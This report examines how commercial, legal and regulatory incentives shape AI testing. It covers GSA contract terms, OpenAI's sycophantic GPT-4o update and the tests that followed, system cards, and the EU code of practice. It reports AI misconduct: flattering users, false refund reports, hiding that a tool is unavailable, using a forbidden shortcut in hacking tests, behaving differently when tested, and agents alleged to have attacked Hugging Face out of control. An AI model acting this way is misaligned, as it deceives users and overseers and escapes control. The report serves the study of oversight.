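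| OMB memo, minimum | Complaints channel; model, system or data card | Only what the card happens to include | Only what the card happens to include |
| OMB memo, optional extras | Test results and methods | No test results | Scores for honesty in answers |
| GSA's March draft | Testing methods, known biases and government tests | Government tests of "safety", which GSA did not define | Human oversight and summaries of an agent's steps |

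Of these documents, GSA's request for summaries of an agent's steps comes closest to addressing hidden mistakes. A reliable record of those steps would expose a false report, but a summary written by the same agent might repeat it. Contractors also resisted this requirement. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that one industry coalition told GSA its members could not generally make model providers disclose that much, or guarantee that a model is neutral.

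The final clause requires vendors to tell the government within seven days about a change that substantially weakens a model's safety guardrails. It doesn't require them to have tested for dangers that existed before the change.

One provision in GSA's March draft could have weakened safeguards directly. It would have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If a developer's own rules stopped its model from writing attack code, an agency could have argued that the model had to write it anyway. GSA later dropped the provision. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had opposed the draft along with three other organisations, counted its removal as an improvement.

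The questions don't cover weapons, but the government handles those risks separately. Vought's memo explicitly excludes agencies' work on general methods for testing and red-teaming AI. Much of that work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department created in June 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute. The department assigned the center to evaluate models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the institute test major models before and after release.

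Agencies can reasonably leave weapons tests to these specialists, just as the airline can leave them to the model developer. But the companies' agreements with the institute were voluntary, while a vendor that breaks a contract term on political neutrality can lose money. The government has therefore attached clearer financial penalties to political bias than to helping users with weapons.

An agency could also adopt a free, open model without a federal security review or bias disclosures from a vendor. In August 2026, White House officials said the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change, according to a New York Times report that Will cites. Vought's memo does not require agencies to apply the neutrality terms to models they obtain under free, open-source licences, although it tells them to look into such models before using them.

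### Accuracy or political pressure

Supporters can make a strong case for the rule as an ordinary demand for quality. Agencies use these models to summarise evidence and answer the public, and people of every political view depend on the results. An image generator that changes the race of historical figures produces inaccurate images, whatever the developer's motive. The truth-seeking principle would also cover many nonpolitical failures, such as invented facts and false confidence. Even Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the neutrality terms, told Will that the government should evaluate models for bias.

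Critics object mainly to who decides what counts as bias. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Trump gave critics some support at the signing by denouncing "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order names DEI as a dogma but gives no example from the political right, so a developer that wanted to keep its federal contracts would have reason to worry most about complaints of left-wing bias.

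GSA's changes addressed part of this criticism. By October it had removed the reference to DEI and the ban on partisan judgments, leaving a duty to aim for accuracy and objectivity, which most developers would accept. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also opposed the earlier terms, told Will that the final version leaves less room for political abuse. But Anex-Ries thought an official could still interpret "objectivity" broadly enough to pressure a vendor, and McSherry did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The executive order behind the clause also remains in force.

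The government could settle some of this disagreement by publishing sample questions and its grading rules. Outsiders could then swap the political side of each question and check whether the same kind of answer still passed. A secret test with no pass mark gives vendors an incentive to guess what the current administration dislikes and train their models to avoid it. A future administration with different politics could use the same clause in the same way.

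## The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the tests that followed

In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their own interest. That month it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy, and after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, it added tests for related harms. It also published a test for political bias, after years of complaints about such bias in ChatGPT.

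### How the update learned to flatter

OpenAI's first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described the training and the tests in more detail.

OpenAI updates its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

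A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and the model could reply in two ways:

| Reply | Score from the main signal | Score from user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If *w* is the weight on user feedback, the total reward for each reply is

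(1 − *w*)·(main score) + *w*·(feedback score).

This gives 0.8 − 0.4*w* for honest criticism and 0.5 + 0.4*w* for flattery, so training favours flattery once *w* passes 0.375. Suppose *w* starts at 0.30 and two separate changes each add 0.05. Honest criticism still scores higher after either change alone, but the two together raise *w* to 0.40, so training favours flattery even though nobody chose that outcome.

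OpenAI said the model not only gave excessive compliments but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of an exchange in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

### The checks it went through

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for this update |
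|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Not published |
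| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed | None |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, so the update presumably passed them.

The user trial had a serious weakness because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just started training the model to earn good ones. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do better in the trial even if its advice had not improved.

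The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because users had liked it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this decision the biggest mistake. Power's account of blame would predict the decision, because good test results are easier to defend than a feeling.

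OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users. But OpenAI had not turned any of this work into a release test.

OpenAI had more formal procedures for severe misuse. It checked potentially frontier models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, while its tests for deception and false statements mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch. Work on severe misuse may have crowded out tests for problems like sycophancy, but OpenAI did not say that it had run out of staff or time. It said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

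OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why flattery counts as misalignment

By praising users excessively, the model went against OpenAI's stated intentions while doing well on the wrong objective. OpenAI wanted replies that helped people, but it rewarded replies that people approved of. These are often the same, but the model learned to win approval even when they differ. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it, so that its responses look better without being better.

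OpenAI's accounts don't suggest that the model planned its sycophancy or tried to conceal it, so this is a much milder case than a model that sabotages its own shutdown. The difficulty for testers is similar, though, because the behaviour improved one of the scores they used to judge the model.

The states that later sued OpenAI allege that it deliberately designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust. If they are right, the agreeableness served OpenAI's interests and went against only those of its users. A new test would also do less good, because tests help a company find problems it has overlooked, and OpenAI would have already accepted this one.

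### From complaints to lawsuits

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, false statements and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

The promise about deception is some of the best evidence that brand risk can complement misalignment evaluation. Public embarrassment over flattery led OpenAI to promise that the results of tests for deception, a more serious failure, could block a release. It made this promise more than three months before the first of the lawsuits over suicides, so reputation was enough to prompt it. We don't know how often OpenAI has since held back a model because of deception.

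Legal pressure increased in August 2025, when a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, raised the case with OpenAI's leaders and said in September that their response had "encouraged" him (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could fall short in long conversations. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it said it planned to send conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which had followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests.

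On 27 October, OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental-health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It already tested for suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's researchers had been studying emotional reliance before the April update, and when the company launched GPT-5 in early August, it said it was developing better benchmarks for emotional distress, so the lawsuit probably did not start this work. As with political bias, outside pressure more plausibly affected how quickly existing research became a routine test and how much of it OpenAI published.

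### What the new tests measured

The October announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also estimated how many people were at risk:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

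OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people. The estimates are uncertain because a detector for something this rare will also flag many harmless conversations, and one person can appear in more than one row.

Because such conversations are rare, a test based on typical chats would contain very few of them. OpenAI instead collected difficult cases, and a language model checked whether each reply broke the company's rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the version of GPT-5 from 15 August with an update from 3 October:

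| Test | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user shows intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI released the August version almost four months after the GPT-4o update and ran the two new tests on it only afterwards. At release, the company therefore did not know that the model would fail nearly three-quarters of these hard mental-health cases.

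The improvement is probably real but smaller than the scores suggest. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall would usually score higher on those cases, because it would make some of its mistakes on others. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the model may have learned to follow the guides better than it learned to help people in distress.

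Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. This improvement is smaller than the one in the automated scores, but the two aren't directly comparable because they use different baseline models. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, which limits the precision of any such test.

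Neither new test measures sycophancy in general. A model that praised a hopeless business plan, or dropped a correct answer when the user objected, could pass both. A tester could check for sycophancy more broadly by asking the same question on behalf of people with opposite opinions and seeing whether the answer changed to match. The October addendum includes no score from such a test, though OpenAI may have run one or reported it elsewhere.

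Nothing in the addendum suggests that the new tests displaced older ones on harmful content. OpenAI reported results for all 11 existing categories, such as hate and personal data, and the model improved on ten. The model's rate of false answers on a set of factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. The addendum covers one update to a chat model and reports no tests for deception or dangerous capabilities, so it can't show whether those tests gained or lost resources.

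### Eight states go to court

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. The Iowa Attorney General's copy of the letter lists 13 recipients, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose rules on chats with children had caused a scandal that summer. The attorneys general asked developers to test for these outputs before release and to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, according to California Insider's *Tech companies should curb sycophantic and delusional AI outputs, attorneys general say*. Officials thus expected OpenAI's competitors to test for the sycophancy seen in its GPT-4o update.

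In January 2026, Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in what Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm to children. In June, Florida sued OpenAI, and a coalition of 42 states demanded the company's records on subjects including sycophancy, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

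On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT earned users' trust by imitating compassion, then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. They also say OpenAI misled the public into thinking ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

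OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young people that many competitors lack, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average gives little information about the small number of heavy users who are probably at most risk.

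The states are relying mainly on consumer protection law, which makes OpenAI's public statements about safety central to their suits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the suits to New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. Sums that large could justify a large budget for testing how a company's chatbot talks to vulnerable people.

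### Failures that are rare, hidden or irreversible

The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was unusually easy to catch and reverse. Users noticed the flattery within days, it was clear which company had made the model, and OpenAI still had the previous version. Many of the failures that worry safety researchers would be harder to notice, trace to a company, or undo.

Rare failures may not appear in a trial. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. A trial of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including a case. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, there would be about 500 cases in the first week after release. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Relying on real-world use is reasonable for changes in tone, but it would be a terrible way to discover that a model helps people make biological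 weapons.

OpenAI's deliberately difficult mental-health cases are a better approach because testers can collect hard examples of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. But testers first need to know what to look for. OpenAI could draw on real conversations and advice from more than 170 clinicians, while nobody has comparable experience of a model trying to escape human control.

Hidden failures don't lead to complaints or lawsuits until somebody finds them. Even sycophancy was partly hidden, because a person who enjoys bad advice may give it a thumbs-up. The airline may eventually spot its agent's false refund reports in its accounts, but an agent that behaved well whenever it detected a test would leave less evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents attacked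 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The deaths in the lawsuits were irreversible, but the harm came one person at a time, so OpenAI could still learn from them and improve later models. A single catastrophe would not leave that opportunity. The threat of a lawsuit would also have limited influence on the company beforehand, because its losses are capped. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI and already discusses bankruptcy.

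Some plaintiffs are trying to prevent catastrophes. The eight states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that nonprofit groups sued several developers in November 2026, claiming the companies were knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. If courts granted such requests, companies would have a reason to test for failures that had not yet harmed anyone. Judges would have to decide what counts as good evidence of alignment, which researchers have not settled.

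Consumer protection law could also apply to a hidden or rare failure if a company promised to test for it and didn't. A company could reduce its legal risk by running the tests, but it could also make vaguer promises or publish less about its mistakes. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o against the company, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Lawyers at other companies may advise against publishing such a frank account of a failed release.

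## What model developers report at release

Developers of general-purpose models often publish a system card or similar report with each new model, so outsiders can compare their disclosures from year to year. Among these developers, more testing for severe risks such as weapons or deception could crowd out social-impact evaluation, whereas the worry elsewhere is that tests for insults or hiring bias might crowd out severe-risk tests. The developers' reports have become less detailed on bias and environmental impact, but there is little evidence that severe-risk testing is the reason.

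### How much detail developers give

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, the oldest from 2018 and the newest from 2025. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects and gave each a score from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the developer reported no evaluation
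- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, such as a benchmark score
- 3 for enough detail to understand the test and its limits.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The scoring accounts for part of this gap. A developer gets a zero for every subject its release report leaves out, while an academic who publishes a study of bias gets no zeros for ignoring the other six subjects. Counting only the subjects that developers mentioned in their release reports raises their average to about 1.7, still well below the third-party average. Companies' release reports averaged only 0.56, so the 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later, which tended to be fuller.

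In this table, the middle column covers all 186 release reports, including those from universities and non-profits, and the last column covers companies only.

| Subject | Share of release reports that mentioned it | Companies' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.51 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.59 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 0.70 |
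| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.30 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 8% | 0.13 |

Sensitive content came first on both measures, but half of the release reports didn't mention it. We would expect it to rank first if brand risk shapes what companies test, although few of the world's largest companies named toxic content among their AI risks.

Reuel and colleagues published average scores for each quarter. Combining these into years gives the following:

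| Year | Release reports | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Environmental reporting fell the most, mainly between 2022 and 2023. Reporting on bias fell later and less steadily. Its score dropped to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 and was back up to 1.09 a year later, though only 11 models came out in that quarter.

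Some of the decline may come from newer developers that publish very little, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for the most recent model in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

The scores measure how fully a developer describes a test, so a bad test described in detail could still get a 3, and a good but unpublished test would get a 0.

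### What people in the field gave as reasons

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on evaluations or model development. Five were at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation.

One of the university researchers said companies focus on toxicity because it is "in the corporate risk management model", and thought bias and unequal performance were less closely tied to a company's reputation. With the airline's customer-service agent, for example, insults are obvious at once, but unequal refunds are easy to miss.

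A person who works on model design at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another company employee said that firms leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

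These remarks support the idea that company risk decides which tests a developer runs or reports. However, a third employee said sensitive content gets attention because it is easier to define and measure than the other subjects. The third-party results offer some support for this explanation, since sensitive content made up 1,388 of the 2,719 in the dataset even though academics have no product to protect. That share may be inflated, because the researchers searched for sensitive content with broad terms such as "harm" and "culture".

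The interviews have other weaknesses as evidence. The interviewers showed people charts of the trends before asking about their causes, so some answers may be guesses about other companies. The remark about corporate risk management came from someone who doesn't work at a company. And "downplay" could mean that a company tests less for bias, or that it tests as much as before and publishes less.

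### What companies study

Research papers are another sign of what developers pay attention to. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help them pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects.

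The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. University papers on ethics and bias had much more influence than company papers on those subjects. This looks like the reverse shift, from bias to misalignment, but the alignment category was broad enough to include work on making models more useful to customers, so some of its growth may have been ordinary product development.

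Strauss and colleagues also report that 4% of company papers covered high-risk areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. This figure comes from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The researchers split each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, 67 of 1,527 company papers covered these areas, compared with 217 of 3,578 university papers, or 6%.

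Both percentages are probably too low. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search would have missed a study that referred only to patients and diagnoses. The gap between 4% and 6% is also fairly small. The individual areas differ more:

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
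| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, and about misinformation at a third of the rate. Customers quickly lose patience with a product that makes things up, while misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. The pattern therefore fits quite well with companies focusing on risks to their own business, though the numbers are small.

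Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to an "x-risk" ideology that centers on unlikely catastrophes and on the model itself as the main danger. If they are right about the ideology, concern about severe risks has pushed out other work. But they infer its influence from the field's history and from what companies publish, without evidence of how any company set its research budget. They also left out system cards, so a company could test every model for misinformation without appearing in their count.

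### The balance in recent system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Readers can estimate the number of pages on each subject from its table of contents.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | 49 |
| Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and overall alignment risk | 31 |
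| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Cyberattacks | 14 |
| Misuse of agents and hidden instructions in material they read | 13 |
| Harmful requests, child safety and mental health | 11 |
| Bias, political even-handedness and election integrity | 7 |

Misalignment gets seven times as much space as bias, politics and elections combined. Only about three pages cover the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test for social stereotypes. The table of contents has no heading for privacy or environmental impact.

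Page counts exaggerate the difference in effort, because a developer can report thousands of bias questions in one small table but may need several pages to explain how a model worked around its restrictions. Still, the card's summary has a similar emphasis. In it, Anthropic describes the misalignment findings at length, including unflattering ones, such as that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It gives no specific result for bias. In the abstract of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists tests for severe risks, cyberattacks, alignment and welfare, but not bias. The card may well cover bias too, since an abstract needn't mention every test.

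OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes several misalignment tests that closely resemble ones a buyer might want for the airline's agent. In one, testers give the model a task that requires a search tool, make the tool unavailable and check whether the model admits that it is unavailable. At the highest level of reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding sessions. A monitoring system flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's.

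The Astra card still includes the tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies that OpenAI introduced after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. These tests now include simulated users who keep a difficult conversation going over many messages. The card also has separate tests for users under 18.

One of the misalignment tests shows how a public failure can lead to more work on severe risks. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the systems around them. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI developed this test after the Hugging Face incident, in which similar exercises played a central part. The incident had hurt another company and embarrassed OpenAI, so company risk gave OpenAI a reason to test for misalignment. OpenAI may also have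 had other reasons, since a model that attacks outside systems is dangerous whether or not the public hears about it.

A count from 2026 can't show whether these proportions have changed, but the *International AI Safety Report*, written by independent experts, does allow a comparison between years. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, to complement other assessments of the broader issues, including one by a United Nations panel. The experts had no product to sell, so attention can shift towards severe risks even when no company is trying to protect itself.

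### Whether severe-risk testing displaced the rest

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out evaluations of severe risks, including developers' joint reports with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. A developer could have doubled its tests for help with biological weapons, or stopped them, without changing its score. Their data therefore cannot show that one kind of testing displaced the other.

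Still, their scores are rough evidence that severe-risk testing doesn't usually crowd out work on bias. If it did, the companies best known for severe-risk testing should report the least about bias. The five companies that Strauss and colleagues studied, all of which have frontier safety frameworks, averaged about 1.5 for bias across 57 release reports, while the other companies averaged about 0.3. The five are rich enough to do more of everything, so this doesn't show that the two kinds of testing help each other. Each of the five might also have done more on bias if it had spent less on severe risks.

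The timing of the decline in environmental reporting also makes crowding out an unlikely cause. The largest drop came in 2023, before Google, Microsoft and most other developers had a frontier safety framework. Estimating a model's energy use also takes little time from the biologists and red teams who test for severe risks. In the model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, γ should therefore be close to zero, so a fall in the payoff from reporting explains the decline better than competition for staff. The employee's remark that companies don't want to look bad fits that explanation.

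Bias is harder to explain. Testers can run bias and misalignment evaluations with the same engineers, computers and launch date, so crowding out is at least possible. There are several other candidates:

- **Political climate.** One company employee gave this as a reason for downplaying bias. But the average score for bias was already very low in the third quarter of 2024, before the US presidential election, and it recovered in the quarter when President Trump signed the order against "woke AI". Politics may have affected some companies, but it does not fit the overall timing well.
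- **Poor methods.** The university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and lacks good evaluations. This could explain why scores are always low, but not why they fell, unless developers lost confidence in tests they had once used.
- **Tests that became too easy.** Developers may stop reporting a test once every model passes it. OpenAI dropped two older tests for hidden instructions from its card for this reason, and some bias benchmarks may have gone the same way.
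- **Reporting choices.** A company may test for bias and publish the results later, or never. OpenAI released fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model itself.

Developers' choices about what to publish probably best explain the decline in environmental reporting, since earlier reports show that they could produce the figures. For bias, any combination of these causes is plausible, and severe-risk testing may have contributed.

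Researchers could look for signs of displacement without confidential records by scoring the same 186 reports for dangerous-capability and misalignment evaluation on the same 0-to-3 scale. If a developer's bias score tended to fall when these scores rose, and stayed steady otherwise, the case for displacement would be much stronger. This would still only describe the reports, so researchers would need data on staff and computing budgets to show that the tests themselves had changed.

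### Which tests outsiders can take over

Developers can defend an emphasis on severe risks even if it means they do less work on bias. Anyone with access to a released model can test it for bias, and the dataset has 465 third-party results on bias. Tests for misalignment depend much more on the developer's cooperation. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and no access to the reasoning of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't compare the two models' reasoning. It also found that Astra often recognised when it was being tested, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. A developer can study the model for longer, look at its training data and run it with the safeguards off.

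Outside studies of a released model come too late to influence the decision to release it or to help the people already using it. Outsiders also mostly study well-known models, especially American ones, so a bias in a less popular model may go unnoticed.

Only developers can report on some subjects. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party results on the working conditions of labellers and moderators, because only the developers and their contractors know whom they hire and on what terms. Anthropic's September card has one paragraph on the subject, which commits the company to fair pay and safe workplaces but contains no figures. Assessing environmental impact also requires the developer's records, and sometimes those of its computing providers. One of the company employees said that some providers won't even disclose a data centre's zip code, which a developer would need to work out how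 clean its electricity is.

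## Laws that require tests for catastrophic risk and loss of control

Developers choose most of what goes into a system card, but the European Union (EU) and California now require some developers to assess severe risks and report what they find. These rules should lead to more tests for severe risks, because a developer that wants to avoid a fine has to consider whether its model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. How thoroughly it has to investigate depends largely on who decides what counts as a good test.

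### The four risks in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", roughly those that arise from very capable models and could spread widely across the EU. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in some other way.

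The code's safety chapter, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Weapons.** The model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control.** People could become unable to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
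- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Misalignment evaluation is part of compliance because the code lists deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals among the possible causes of loss of control. For each risk, signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Red teams that only work through a list, as some in China do, would not meet this requirement.

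The code also sets standards for the tests. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full ability, using at least a likely attacker's skills and the tools the model will have in real products. They must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They must check whether safeguards survive attempts to break them.

The code suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most risks and entitles outside evaluators to adequate time. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have given other outside testers longer.

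Signatories need qualified outside evaluators as well as their own, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more capable or risky than one the company has already assessed. The second is for a company that looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot because few organisations know how to test for loss of control.

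Signatories must also consider other possible systemic risks, and the code's examples include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment. But a company has to evaluate these only if it concludes they are systemic. In the two-task model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, the code therefore strengthens the incentive for severe-risk testing much more than the incentive for bias testing. The code requires adequate staff and computing for managing systemic risks, which should help if companies hire more people. If they move engineers from bias testing instead, the code could reduce bias testing.

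The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. Many signatories therefore probably don't have to run the safety chapter's tests.

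### How the EU enforces the rules

Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report (高, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for skipping an evaluation, even if nobody had been hurt. This avoids the problem Shavell identified with making companies pay only after a disaster.

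The Commission's AI Office has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A year earlier, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

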